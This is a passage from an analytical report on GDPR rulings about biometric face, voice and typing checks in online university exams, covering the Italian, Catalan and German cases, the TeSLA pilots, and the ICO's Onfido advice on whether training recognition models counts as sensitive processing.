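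In its October 2025 defence, eCampus accepted that it was performing a public-interest task and promised to change its legal basis if it used such a system again. The Garante treats private universities like public ones here, because both serve the same public interest. But the only rules eCampus had cited were guidelines from Italy's university evaluation agency, which require online courses to explain how they verify attendance. The guidelines did not mention biometrics, and the Garante held that neither their legal rank nor their content was sufficient.

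The Italian position is stricter than the Catalan one. The Catalan authority accepts explicit consent if students have a real alternative, but the Garante Privacy says consent cannot be the basis for this processing because the university is performing a public task. On the Garante's reasoning, no university can lawfully deploy biometric monitoring until a law provides for it, even if every student is offered an exam hall. This conflicts with Constructor's argument that Italian regulators reject only the way institutions deploy the monitoring.

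### What eCampus kept

The eCampus decision also covers storage in the most detail. The university originally planned to keep the data for up to twelve months, to cover a course of five or six months and any disputes afterwards. The Garante found that the university did not need the data for that long, whatever the result of a check. If the software had recognised the student, there was no reason to keep her data after the course or exam. If it had not, staff were supposed to identify her by sight anyway.

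In July 2024, eCampus changed the system to delete both templates immediately after each comparison, along with the new webcam picture if the faces matched. If they did not match, it kept the picture until the oral exam as evidence that the student had been absent or had sent someone else. A digital watermark was meant to prevent anyone from making a new template from the picture. The Garante still found a breach, because the university could have identified the student by sight straight away.

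Keeping the data too long breached the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation, as well as Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into a system's design and default settings. The university had also not carried out an impact assessment before it started using the system. It first told the Garante that it saw no high risk, then in December 2024 submitted an unsigned spreadsheet without a reliable date. By then the system had been out of use for a month. The Garante fined the university €50,000, taking into account its cooperation and its decision to stop using the system.

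Deleting pictures promptly makes a system harder to check for errors. At a false rejection rate of 2%, the software would wrongly reject nine students in a class of 450 each time the lecturer started a check, and their pictures would be the most useful for finding out what had gone wrong. Without storing any faces, the university could still roughly estimate the false rejection rate by counting how often staff overruled the software, but it could not tell whether bad lighting or darker skin had caused the failures.

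### Erfurt: Instagram photographs and pandemic exams

In the German case, a student training to be a primary school teacher at the University of Erfurt took twelve remote exams, some of them for practice, between June 2020 and February 2021. The exams ran on WISEflow, a platform from the Danish company UNIwise that used Amazon Rekognition for face recognition. The software compared webcam pictures taken at irregular intervals with a reference picture and alerted the invigilator if the match score fell below 99%, which the student's score never did. A score of 99% on the software's own scale does not mean a 99% probability that the right person is sitting there.

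She sued for at least €1,000 with the support of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, and lost in the Erfurt Regional Court in October 2024. The university told the courts that Thuringia's data protection commissioner had checked the system and found it compliant. In November 2025 the Thüringer OLG (2025), the state's higher regional court, ruled in case 3 U 885/24 that the processing had been unlawful.

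The court examined three Article 9 exceptions. The student had chosen to take her exams off campus and had sat for the reference picture, but neither act was explicit consent to face recognition. The university should have informed her specifically about the biometric processing and obtained a declaration that referred to it.

The university also relied on Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that a person has manifestly made public. The student had posted pictures of her face on Instagram since 2015. The court replied that she had published photographs, not biometric data, and had only made it possible for others to extract such data from them.

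The court accepted that holding exams during the pandemic might have served a substantial public interest to some extent. But it found that this did not require biometric processing without explicit consent, especially as there were other ways to hold exams. Students without a webcam or a good connection could take them on campus, and anyone could wait until the restrictions ended. A student with working equipment was not entitled to the campus options, so she had fewer alternatives. Unlike the Spanish and Italian authorities, the court did not decide whether the state's legislation was specific enough.

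Human review did help the university under Article 22. The court found no breach because a low score only led an invigilator to look into possible cheating and did not itself have legal or similar effects. In Italy, human review had not taken the software outside Article 9. The two rulings are compatible because Article 9 concerns the data a system processes, while Article 22 concerns the decisions that follow.

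Köcher (2026) presented the ruling in *Proctoring illegal?* at a conference on Germany's research network in March 2026. The OECD's *German Court Bans AI-Based Biometric Checks in Online Exams* describes a matching case but doesn't name the court. "Bans" overstates the ruling, because the court ordered one university to compensate one student and left room for face recognition with explicit consent. The University of Erfurt's undated privacy notice for WISEflow, *Datenschutzerklärung zur Nutzung von WISEflow an der Universität Erfurt*, names consent as the exception for biometric data.

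### Two hundred euros for distress

Article 82 entitles people to compensation for material or non-material damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. Claimants must show that they suffered damage, but it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

The student testified that throughout her exams she had been afraid of moving her head in a way that would lower the score and make the invigilator suspect her. The lower court thought that ordinary video monitoring would have worried her just as much. The Thüringer OLG disagreed, because with ordinary video a person has to see something suspicious before investigating, whereas here software triggered the investigation and the student could not influence it. It held that she was entitled to compensation for feeling at the mercy of the technology.

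The court awarded her €200. It considered the distress minor because it occurred only during the exams, an alert would have led only to a review, and she had probably got used to the system after several exams without an alert. She also had to pay 80% of the legal costs, so few students would sue without an organisation behind them. Many claims together could still be expensive for a university. If all 31,501 students in the Catalan case could prove similar distress, €200 each would come to €6.3 million, 315 times the fine.

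Her other claim, for loss of control over her data, failed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in November 2024 that such a loss can itself be damage, but the Thuringian court decided that she had already lost control of her facial biometric data by posting photographs publicly. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that she had not published any biometric data. The court's reasoning also rules out the same claim for most students with a public social media account, even though the court acknowledged that strangers who extracted biometric data from the students' pictures would usually be acting unlawfully.

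The table compares the four decisions, all of which concern use.

| Case | Ground or defence | Why it failed | Alternative named | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open University of Catalonia | Contract and legitimate interest; data said to fall outside Article 9 | 1:1 checks fall under Article 9; no exception applied and no statute existed | Exam in person or live oral exam, at the student's choice | €20,000 fine and an order to offer both |
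| Bocconi | Denied processing biometric data | The software made a face template; no law authorised it | None in EDRi's account | €200,000 fine, later €150,000 according to Constructor |
| eCampus | Consent, then public interest | Consent was unsuitable and not free; guidelines are not a specific law | Identification by sight | €50,000 fine |
| University of Erfurt | Consent, published photographs and public interest | No explicit declaration; photographs are not biometric data; biometrics were not necessary | Exams on campus or after the restrictions | €200 compensation to one student |

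### Can a supplier train on these recordings?

A supplier would have good reason to want such recordings for training. At ten pictures each, the 31,501 Catalan students would provide about 315,000 images taken in real exam conditions. The research collection CASIA-WebFace covers about a third as many people. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone trained a model on the students' images. The Catalan, eCampus and Erfurt decisions do not deal with training, and EDRi does not mention it in connection with Bocconi.

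Decisions from Portugal and Greece deal more directly with suppliers' own use of data. Giannopoulou and colleagues report that the Portuguese authority held an exam software supplier to be a controller for data it uses for its own purposes, such as improving its service. Of the eight exam-monitoring decisions they list, this is the only one that found a breach of purpose limitation. In a case about online schooling, the Greek authority treated the education ministry as a joint controller for processing that a commercial provider carried out for its own purposes, because the ministry had made that processing possible. By the same logic, a university that lets its supplier keep exam recordings shares responsibility for what the supplier does with them.

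The rest is inference from the text of the GDPR. If the university collected the recordings unlawfully, the supplier cannot rely on the compatibility test in Article 6(4) to reuse them, because under recital 50 the original processing must have met all the requirements for lawfulness. Article 17(1)(d) also requires a controller to erase data it has processed unlawfully, unless an exception applies, such as when the data is needed for legal claims. The recordings should therefore be deleted rather than added to a training set. But neither the Catalan resolution nor the eCampus decision orders a supplier to delete anything. The Garante saw no need for further measures because eCampus had stopped using the system and the retention period had expired.

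The supplier's best counterargument is that only the face comparison was unlawful, not the video. Denmark's authority found one university's use of recorded monitoring lawful, according to Giannopoulou and colleagues, and the Erfurt ruling confirms that a photograph is not in itself biometric data. If the university had a separate, valid reason to film the exam, the footage might be lawful even though the templates were not. This argument would not have helped with the eCampus pictures, which the university took solely for the face check. Even with lawful footage, the supplier would need its own legal basis for training. The Catalan authority rejected legitimate interest as a basis for preventing fraud, even though the GDPR explicitly recognises that purpose, so improving a commercial product would be harder to justify. A future law that allowed face checks in exams would not cover training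 either, unless it expressly included it.

Erfurt also shows how hard it can be to find out what a supplier has done. The Thüringer OLG thought the university had probably breached Article 28, because it did not produce its contracts with UNIwise and UNIwise's subcontractors, even after the student disputed that the contracts existed. According to the student, the university also gave three different accounts of when it deleted the face pictures: after six months, immediately after the comparison, and after 80 days. heise online's *OLG Ruling* reported that the court had found the transfer of biometric data to Amazon clearly unlawful, but in the judgment the court called a transfer to the United States unproven and criticised the missing contracts instead.

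Without those contracts, an auditor cannot tell whether the supplier was allowed to reuse the pictures or had to delete them. The university argued that the student had not lost control of her data because its suppliers acted only on its instructions. That defence would have failed if a supplier had trained its own model on her pictures. A student with no public photographs could then have had a stronger claim for loss of control than the one the court rejected.

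## The TeSLA project: collecting faces, voices and typing for research

The Open University of Catalonia (UOC) began leading the TeSLA research project six years before it made face recognition compulsory in its final tests. TeSLA, short for "Adaptive Trust-based e-Assessment System for Learning", ran from January 2016 to 2019 and tested ways of checking who had done online coursework or taken an online exam. According to UOC's *23,000 university students and 500 professors take part in TeSLA e-assessment* (2018), the project had 18 partners and more than €7 million, with funding from the European Commission. Seven universities tried the system on their own students: UOC, the open universities of the Netherlands and the UK, two universities in Sofia, Anadolu in Turkey and Jyväskylä in Finland.

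Only students who signed a consent form took part. The universities used their samples to verify their identity, and the researchers used the results to assess how well the system worked. TeSLA therefore mainly concerns the use of recognition, although its researchers also planned to improve one of the tools with the students' data.

### How the three tools worked

*Enhancing Trust in eAssessment* (Ivanova, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2019) describes each tool. To enrol in face recognition, a student recorded a video of her face from the front and the side, lasting five to seven seconds. A neural network turned the frames into a template. While she worked, the system recorded short clips from time to time, computed an embedding (a list of numbers) for each frame and accepted the frame if its cosine similarity to the template was high enough. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle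 between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Enrolling a voice took much more effort. The student recorded 15 samples of about 15 seconds each, in three sessions ideally several days apart, because a person's voice varies from day to day. The tool reduced each recording to an i-vector, a list of 400 numbers that describes how a voice differs from an average one. It stored all 15 i-vectors and accepted any new recording close enough to one of them. This helped a student with a cold but also gave an impostor 15 chances of a match. I-vectors were a leading method at the time, and neural networks have since largely replaced them.

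The typing tool measured how long a student held down each key and how long she took to move to the next. It stored statistics of these times and later checked whether new typing on the same keyboard matched them. Ivanova and colleagues write that enrolment required a text of 2,500 words. Whitelock, Edwards and Okada give the figure as 250 in *Can e-Authentication Raise the Confidence of both Students and Teachers in Qualifications* (2020), and quote a student who found even that hard to make up. The lower number is more plausible, because Ivanova and colleagues also mention a normal training set of 750 keystrokes, roughly 150 words. The tool suited essays but was of little use in mathematics or computer science, where students type short answers.

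Two other tools were meant to detect attempts to fool the camera with a photograph or a screen, or the microphone with a recording. The designers ignored synthetic voices because they thought students were very unlikely to use them. That assumption is no longer safe, because voice cloning has since become cheap.

The teacher received a separate set of scores for each tool. The biometric tools produced a score about every 30 to 60 seconds, and the screen showed it in green, yellow or red (Knockaert and De Vos, 2019, *Ethical, Legal and Privacy Considerations for Adaptive Systems*).

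### What the error rates measured

Ivanova and colleagues report that the face tool's false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to about 1.1%. The voice tool wrongly accepted 8.85% of impostor samples and wrongly rejected 8.31% of genuine ones. For typing, both rates were close to 2% in preliminary tests with only 150 keystrokes for enrolment.

The face and voice figures come from other datasets, such as the public benchmark MegaFace. Ivanova and colleagues give no error rates for the pilots themselves, which covered students both at home and on campus. The first pilot involved 154 students at UOC and 126 at the campus-based Technical University of Sofia, according to UOC's *Analysis of Blended and Online Institutions using a Trustworthy System*. Both groups tested the face and typing tools, and the UOC group also tested the voice tool. Benchmark results are a poor guide to how the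 tools performed for these students, whose rooms, lighting and microphones differed.

If the voice tool took one sample a minute during a ten-minute speaking test, it would wrongly reject about 25 of the 300 samples from a class of 30 honest students. Ivanova and colleagues, however, consider its error rates reasonably low and no cause for alarm.

They also expected errors to fall when several tools worked together, but whether they do depends on how the results are combined. Suppose the voice and typing tools make independent errors. If a student has to pass both, the false acceptance rate falls to about 0.2%, but the false rejection rate rises to about 10%. If passing either is enough, the two figures are roughly reversed. Software can reduce both errors by merging the scores before it decides, but TeSLA's teachers had to weigh the separate results themselves.

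### How many students took part

CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, gives the official total as 22,941 learners in its article *E-assessment system to eliminate e-learning cheating*. Whitelock and colleagues list 637 students in the first pilot, 4,931 in the second and 17,373 in the third, which add up to the same total. UOC rounds it to around 23,000.

The total may count students twice if they took part in more than one pilot. Whitelock and colleagues refer to 11,102 "unique students" who used the system, far fewer than the participants in the third pilot alone. Repeat participants and people who signed up but never used the tools probably account for some of the difference between that figure and the total.

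The figure of 4,058 students comes from the summary of the same article, which does not define it. It is probably the number who answered at least one questionnaire, since it introduces the survey results and 2,222 students completed questionnaires both before and after using TeSLA. The highest figure, more than 27,000 students at seven universities, appeared in Times Higher Education's *Pilots of £6m anti-cheating tool report successful results* (2018), before the project ended. The final total is over 4,000 lower, and is more reliable because it matches the counts for the individual pilots.

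### What volunteers cannot show

Whitelock and colleagues point out that participants selected themselves twice, because only willing students signed the consent form and only some of those completed the final questionnaire. The 2,222 who answered both questionnaires were a fifth of the 11,102 users. More than half of students reported a positive experience, but these students had chosen both to try the system and to answer questions about it.

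Even students who volunteered for the pilots had reservations. Of 228 Dutch students in the second pilot, 52% did not want to share video of their faces, which TeSLA needed for face enrolment. According to Open University of the Netherlands' *Instruments developed and tested*, 38% did not want to share voice recordings, 38% typing patterns and 30% a photograph. One in ten would share none of these. At the Technical University of Sofia, Ivanova and colleagues surveyed 452 participants, about a third of whom had tested the voice tool. Of those who rated it, 40% were unwilling to use it in all their future assessments and about 20% were willing. Students who refused to join the pilots were presumably even more reluctant.

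Self-selection can also distort error rates. Suppose that a tenth of all students have poor cameras, and that the software wrongly rejects those students 20% of the time and everyone else 2%. The true false rejection rate is 3.8%. If half the students with poor cameras stay away, the pilot will measure about 2.9%. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would reduce the random error but leave this bias in place. People who volunteer for extra identity checks are also less likely to send an impostor, so the pilots could show little about how many real cheats the system would catch.

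This bias is hard to avoid, because valid consent has to be voluntary. A university can still count refusals, ask students anonymously why they refused, and make a special effort to recruit the groups most likely to refuse.

TeSLA did this for students with special educational needs and disabilities, 861 of whom took part across the three pilots. Whitelock and colleagues found that approaching them individually worked best. Reasons for declining included health problems, the consent form and the lack of a webcam or microphone. Participants welcomed the chance to take exams at home, which saved travel and could help students with severe physical disabilities stay at university, but most did not want online exams to replace those on campus, where they met other students. Many of the accessibility problems came from the universities' learning platforms rather than from TeSLA. Deaf students and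 those with impaired vision faced the greatest difficulties.

Uotinen, Ladonlahti and Laamanen (2020), in *Developing E-Authentication for E-Assessment*, studied the experiences of 15 such students who tested all the tools. Tests with 15 students can show that a screen reader misses a button, but they cannot establish an error rate. Even if a tool worked for all 15, it could fail for up to 18% of similar students (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Measuring errors by disability also requires recording each student's disability, which is health data and therefore special category data.

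### The consent form and the coded identity

The TeSLA project started under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, and the GDPR began to apply more than two years later. Knockaert and De Vos, who worked on TeSLA's legal and ethical side at the University of Namur in Belgium, treated each university as the controller for its own students' data and TeSLA as the processor. This division suits the identity checks but is less convincing for the research, because the partners decided together what to test, which suggests joint control under Article 26.

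Knockaert and De Vos saw explicit consent as the only available ground for processing faces and voices. The consent form appeared on the student's screen when she first used the system, separately from other text, and she had to click to accept. It listed the controller, the processor, the project's goals, the data collected, the purposes, the storage period and her rights. Software at the university checked that she had signed before TeSLA processed her data.

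Knockaert and De Vos did not regard typing patterns as sensitive data. The tool existed to confirm who was typing, so this is hard to reconcile with Article 4(14), which includes behavioural traits in its definition of biometric data. Knockaert and De Vos did treat voice as sensitive, yet Ivanova and colleagues report lower error rates for typing than for voice. This counts against the argument that typing identifies people too weakly to qualify, although they do call it a "soft" biometric.

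Software replaced the student's name with a random code, the TeSLA ID, before any sample left the university. The university kept the table linking codes to names, and each tool had its own database so that one leak would not expose everything. Kiennert, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Conception Paradigms on Data Protection in E-Learning Platforms*, point out that the code did not change between sessions. TeSLA could therefore follow a student's scores over time without knowing her name, and someone could later use that history to predict who was likely to cheat. Students with cheap webcams might look suspicious because their samples were worse. The project did no such profiling, but it had no technical barrier against it.

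The original design let teachers see only the scores. The project later allowed them to open samples that matched poorly, so that they would not punish honest students for the software's mistakes. Without those samples, teachers could not tell a bad camera angle from an impostor. But Kiennert and colleagues object that almost every student will produce at least one bad sample in a session, for example when her face is not clearly visible. Teachers would therefore often have access to the images and recordings that the design was supposed to keep from them.

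Knockaert and De Vos suggested storing the data until the project ended. For any later use of TeSLA, they proposed keeping the data for as long as it took to check a fraud alert, or until the student could no longer appeal. Italy's regulator might consider the appeal period too long, since it later objected when eCampus kept unmatched pictures until the oral exam.

### What the Namur team found wrong

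The form met the legal requirements on paper, but students had a weaker choice in practice. A student who refused could either take an exam entirely outside TeSLA or use a different combination of its tools, depending on what her teacher offered. Many students told the Namur researchers that the second option would not reassure them if they distrusted the system. It also subjected students in the same exam to different levels of monitoring and let a cheat pick the combination that was easiest to fool. The first option was fairer, but if many students refused, teachers would have to organise the conventional exams that TeSLA was meant to make unnecessary. Kiennert and colleagues add that each university decided the consequences of refusing, with no guarantees from TeSLA.

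Consent also has to be informed, and interviews at four of the universities showed that some students misunderstood the system. Many thought the face tool could interpret their actions, and some believed a person was watching them live through the webcam. They did not know whether they could leave their desks or keep paper on them.

Five out of eight teachers found the scores hard to understand, and a few imagined using them to build long-term profiles of their students, which the consent form did not mention. The project considered giving teachers a single summary result, but decided against it because the software would effectively have judged the student for them. Knockaert and De Vos insisted that a red score was only a clue, and that a teacher needed other evidence before accusing anyone.

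### Did the students' samples train a model?

Each tool stored separate data for each student: a face template, a set of i-vectors or a model of her typing. As with any enrolment, adding this data did not change the shared software. The typing tool came from Watchful Software, which already had a product called TypeWatch, according to ITPro's *EU-funded project calls on advanced authentication tech to stamp out student cheats*.

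The origin of the face network is less clear. Ivanova and colleagues write that the project had "retrained" it with "GDPR compliant training data", but they do not say whose faces the data contained. The partners did have access to other images. CORDIS's *An Adaptive Trust-based e-assesment System for Learning* lists a paper on AgeDB, a database of faces photographed outside the laboratory, and another on a method for training face recognition networks.

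Ivanova and colleagues said they planned to tune the voice tool with student recordings from the large-scale pilots, and they expected this to produce far fewer errors. Tuning could mean moving the threshold, which changes one number, or recalculating the statistical model that produces the i-vectors, which is training in the full sense. There is no sign that they did either. The evidence therefore shows that the project used students' samples to create individual templates, but not that it used them to train a shared model.

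Even the plan raises a legal problem. Knockaert and De Vos write that the samples are collected to certify the student's real identity, and improving a tool for future users is a different purpose. The project would have needed consent for that second purpose, or it could have tried to rely on the GDPR's special rules for research.

### What the GDPR relaxes for research

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research, though the European Commission has proposed adding a definition. Under Recital 159, the term should be read broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, which easily covers a project like TeSLA. Several rules become less strict if the project applies the safeguards in Article 89(1), such as pseudonymisation where it is compatible with the research.

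| Rule | What changes for research | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (Art. 5(1)(b)) | Reuse for research counts as compatible with the original purpose | The safeguards in Article 89(1) |
| Storage limitation (Art. 5(1)(e)) | The controller may keep identifiable data for longer | It may use the data kept for longer only for research, archiving or statistics |
| Ban on special category data (Art. 9(2)(j)) | Research can be an exception without consent | A Union or national law must provide for it, with specific safeguards |
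| Information (Arts. 13 and 14) | A controller that got the data from somebody else need not inform each person if this would take disproportionate effort | A controller that collected data from the student must tell her before reusing it |
| Access, correction, restriction and objection (Art. 89(2)) | Union or national law may limit these rights if they would seriously impair the research | Without such a law, the rights apply as usual |
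| Erasure (Art. 17(3)(d)) | The controller may refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research | It must be able to show this |

The research regime does not remove the need for a legal basis, data minimisation, security or an impact assessment. If researchers can achieve their aim with data that no longer identifies anyone, Article 89(1) requires them to do so. That is difficult with faces and voices because a recognition tool needs the features that identify people.

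Suppose UOC had wanted to tune the voice tool with the 15 recordings a student had made to enrol. Article 5(1)(b) would have treated this new purpose as compatible with the old one, but the university would still have had to tell her first. It would also have needed an Article 9 exception, such as new consent, if the tuning involved processing sensitive data. Whether training does so is disputed. Recital 33 allows people to consent to an area of research when researchers cannot yet specify every purpose, so a separate question about research on voice recognition might have solved the problem.

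Most assessments in the third pilot also counted towards students' grades. Under Article 89(4), when processing serves both research and another purpose, any exemptions from students' rights apply only to the research. A national law might therefore have let researchers refuse a student access to her data in a study of error rates, but the research exemption could not have let her teacher withhold the score used to accuse her of cheating.

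The longer storage period lets others check the results. In a model case from *Dissemination of results*, part of PANELFIT's guidelines on data protection in research, a team tests a biometric system, publishes its code and then deletes all the participants' personal data. Other researchers can test the code on new people, but they can no longer check the original error rates or find out which participants the system failed. Keeping the samples in coded form under restricted access would allow these checks, but it would also prolong the risk of leaks.

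### From prototype to product

According to CORDIS, TeSLA had released an open-source version of its software and was preparing a commercial one when the project ended. Publishing software does not by itself disclose any student's template. But a university that installs it to check exams is not doing research, so it cannot rely on the rules in the table and must meet all the ordinary requirements for its own students. The volunteers' consent does not cover the next year's students, and keeping data until the end of the project is no longer a meaningful limit.

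If a company that sells the system wants to reuse the volunteers' old samples, its work may still count as research, since recital 159 does not exclude commercial work. For example, it could study why voice recognition fails for certain accents, with a stated method and results that others can check. Routinely adjusting the product before each release is much harder to describe as research. Where the GDPR's research rules do not cover the work, the ordinary rules on reuse apply.

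Watchful sold a typing tool, TypeWatch, and also took part in the project that tested it. Nothing suggests that the company used the students' keystrokes to improve TypeWatch. If it had, calling the project research would not have settled whether this was allowed, because the company would have been pursuing its own purpose.

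## Onfido: whether training counts as processing sensitive biometric data

A supplier that trains a recognition model on students' faces always needs a legal basis under Article 6. It also needs an Article 9 exception if training counts as processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Checking a student's identity at an exam clearly has that purpose. Training differs because the developer already knows which pictures show the same person and wants a model that will mostly recognise other people.

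The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, addressed whether training counts as processing sensitive biometric data in 2020, when it advised Onfido, a company that checks identities for banks and other businesses. Its report covers training on the faces of those businesses' customers, not students.

### How Onfido trained its models

A person who opens a bank account online may have to photograph her passport and take a selfie. Onfido's software estimates whether the passport is genuine and whether the two faces match, and the bank decides what to do with the result. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), Onfido also trained its models on the images it received. Matching a phone selfie to the small portrait in a photographed document is an unusual task, and images from the service itself were the best training data for it. A supplier of exam software could make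 the same argument for training on selfies taken with laptop cameras.

Onfido suspected that its software worked less well for some ethnic groups. In July 2019 it joined the ICO's "sandbox", a programme in which the regulator advises companies on new uses of personal data. Onfido planned to sort images into groups, measure the model's errors for each group, retrain it in several ways and test it again on different images. It grouped people by the country that had issued their document, so anyone with a French passport counted as French and European. This is a crude measure of ethnicity, because France has many citizens of African or Asian descent. The ICO wrote that Onfido had reportedly reduced the bias significantly, but gave no error rates.

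### Why the ICO placed training outside Article 9

The ICO accepted that training produced biometric data that might make it possible to identify people uniquely. But Onfido did not appear to use the data for that purpose during training, so the ICO concluded that it was not special category data. When Onfido checked a customer's identity for a bank, the biometric data did fall under Article 9, because the purpose was to recognise the customer. On this view, a selfie used for training can produce only ordinary personal data, even if checking the customer's identity with the same selfie produces special category data.

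The ICO thought the country labels, however, probably revealed racial or ethnic origin. Such data is sensitive whatever the purpose, so Onfido needed an Article 9 exception for the labels. A company could therefore train a model on a person's face without such an exception, but would need one to record the person's ethnic group to check whether the model treated them fairly.

The ICO considered legitimate interests the most suitable legal basis for the training. It regarded Onfido as a controller because Onfido decided how to combine images from different clients and use them to develop its models. Onfido's impact assessment noted that the improved software might later be applied to the same people, and that stored images could be stolen. The company kept the training images in separate, secure storage, for no longer than the client had specified for the client's own purposes. People could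 object to the training, and the client could then delete their data.

Few people would have known that they could object. Many clients customized the photo screen so that Onfido's name did not appear, and Onfido usually had no contact details for the people photographed. It relied on its clients to inform those people and required them to guarantee by contract that they had done so. A student who takes a selfie in her university's exam portal may also be unaware of the company behind it.

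The ICO's conclusion on Article 9 would apply to students too, since it does not depend on who is in the pictures. Its view on legitimate interests is harder to apply to them, because a student cannot easily change university mid-degree, whereas a bank's customer can usually switch banks. School pupils also have the additional protection that the GDPR gives children.

The ICO's reasoning on Article 9 is brief. It examined Onfido's training methods but did not describe them, so readers cannot tell whether the network had to learn to identify the people in the training set. The ICO wrote that it was "unlikely" that the data was sensitive, and its closing statement that Onfido had probably complied with the law covers only the bias project. The headline of Biometric Update's *Onfido's use of biometric data for bias research meets legal requirements* leaves out this uncertainty.

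### UK law then and now

The UK had left the EU when the report appeared in September 2020, but EU law still applied there until the end of that year. The ICO was therefore interpreting the GDPR itself, together with the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which makes the report more relevant to the EU than a later British decision would be. But the report does not bind any EU authority, and the ICO had already lost its seat on the EDPB.

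The UK has since adopted its own version of the GDPR, with the same wording on this point. *Biometric data guidance* (2024) keeps the distinction the ICO drew for Onfido. Data is biometric because of what it makes possible, but the organisation's purpose in using it determines whether it is special category data.

Other parts of the guidance fit less well with the Onfido report. The ICO now illustrates the research exception in Article 9 with a company that trains and tests a face recognition model on a varied set of biometric samples to reduce bias. The samples vary by age and gender, neither of which is a special category, so the company would need the exception only if the biometric data itself were sensitive. The ICO had denied this in Onfido's case. *Data protection requirements when using biometric data*, an earlier draft of the guidance, contained almost the same example, so it was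 not a last-minute mistake. The ICO may only have wanted to show what counts as research, but a supplier can't safely rely on the 2020 report alone.

The guidance may change again. The web version, the ICO's *Biometric recognition*, is marked as under review because of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act. The ICO also plans a statutory code for organisations that develop or deploy AI, according to Biometric Update's *New AI and biometrics strategy launched by UK ICO*.

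### The case for treating training as sensitive

Three arguments support the broader reading of Article 9. The first, most of which the ICO has already conceded, is that training involves biometric data as Article 4(14) defines it, because an embedding results from technical processing and makes identification possible. The identification does not have to be certain, and *Biometrics in ICT research and innovation* (Ortalda, Rigotti et al., 2022) points out that biometric systems only ever identify people with some degree of probability. However, Article 9 also requires that the data be processed for the purpose of identification.

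Supporters of the broader reading can find the purpose of unique identification in the labels, because the most common training method trains the network to match each picture to the person it shows. Replacing names with codes makes little difference. According to the ICO, an organisation can uniquely identify someone by singling them out, even if it doesn't know who they are.

The training run doesn't seem to identify anyone, because the program already has the label for each picture and uses the network's wrong guesses to adjust the weights. This argument seems weaker for testing. To measure false rejections, the software compares two pictures of the same student and records whether it matched them. An exam check uses the same calculation, but in testing a failed match has no consequences for the student.

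The remaining argument is based on the purpose of the finished product, which is to recognise people. Article 9 refers to identifying "a natural person" and does not specify that this must be the person whose data the controller is processing. Read literally, it would cover using one student's face to build software that recognises others. But the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) refers to the identification of "that natural person", which suggests that the data and the identification must concern the same individual.

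Ortalda and colleagues note that scholars disagree about steps that come before identification, such as storing pictures in a database. They recommend looking at the risk. If the pictures are linked to a recognition system, an intruder could steal them and run them through the software to create new biometric data. Unless the controller can prevent this, they advise treating the pictures as biometric data from the start. A supplier that keeps labelled student selfies next to its recognition software would face this risk. Their advice is sensible for security, but under the GDPR the legal category does not depend on how well a database is protected.

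The ICO's narrower reading fits the wording better if a supplier uses the pictures only to train the network and then discards the embeddings. It is much less convincing if the supplier keeps embeddings linked to individual students, since these could be used as templates.

### How Spain's regulator changed its mind about verification

A favourable reading of Article 9 can disappear quickly, as it did in Spain. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, used to treat biometric data as sensitive only when it was used for identification (1:N), so verification (1:1) fell outside Article 9. Cuatrecasas' *Hacia nuevas restricciones en el uso de datos biométricos* gives the example of a worker whose fingerprint is stored only on a card that she keeps.

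According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AEPD had taken the distinction from a 2012 opinion by the EU regulators' former working party. The AEPD set out this view in a 2020 report on online exams, although it still placed face recognition in those exams under Article 9. *Beyond fingerprints* (Maddio and Iglesias, 2023) found the same view in the AEPD's 2021 guide to data protection at work. In a case about recording working hours, the AEPD said that the category depended on the context, the techniques used and how far they intruded on people's rights.

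The change began with draft guidelines on police use of face recognition, in which the EDPB wrote that verification and identification both involve special category data. In a report published in January 2023 on face recognition for sports fans entering the stands, the AEPD announced that it would change its position if the EDPB kept this wording. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on 26 April 2023, and the AEPD published its guide to attendance monitoring that November.

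LetsLaw's *Facial Recognition* presents this as a victory for the Catalan authority, which had already applied Article 9 to verification when it fined the Open University of Catalonia. LetsLaw's claim that the EDPB compelled the AEPD to change its position is too strong, because EDPB guidelines are not binding and the AEPD had offered to follow them.

ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* explains that the AEPD still considers verification less risky than identification. But using a system only for verification no longer exempts it from Article 9, so employers and universities that had relied on the AEPD's earlier view needed an exception to keep using the same software.

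All of this concerns the use of recognition. The AEPD's new position makes testing a model look more like sensitive processing, because a test consists largely of 1:1 comparisons. It does not settle whether training has the purpose of identifying anyone. The AEPD's 2026 finding on templates stored by the identity company Yoti does not settle this either, because it concerns data kept for later comparison.

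### No ruling from the EDPB or the EU courts

The EDPB's police guidelines allow developers to use personal data to train face recognition only if they have a lawful and legitimate basis, according to a law firm's summary cited in Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*. This condition leaves unclear whether an Article 6 ground is enough. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models does not answer the question because it left Article 9 out of its analysis. France's authority, the CNIL, does not appear to have ruled on it either.

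No EU court appears to have decided whether training a recognition model falls under Article 9. The nearest ruling is the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court held that the ban on processing data that reveals sensitive facts, such as sexual orientation, applies even if the controller is not trying to learn them. That favours a strict approach to Article 9 in general. However, unlike most other categories, biometric data is covered only when it is processed for a specified purpose, and the court did not consider what that purpose includes.

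### Faces, voices and typing under the two readings

Suppose a supplier holds ten exam selfies from each of 3,000 students, labelled with codes, and wants to train a face recognition model. On the narrow reading, it needs only a legal basis under Article 6. If it passed the test for legitimate interests, it could use the selfies of every student who hadn't successfully objected. If 5% of students had done so, it would have 28,500 of the 30,000 selfies.

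On the broad reading, the supplier also needs an Article 9 exception, which for a private company will usually mean explicit consent. If a fifth of the students agree, it can use 6,000 images, compared with almost five times as many on the narrow reading.

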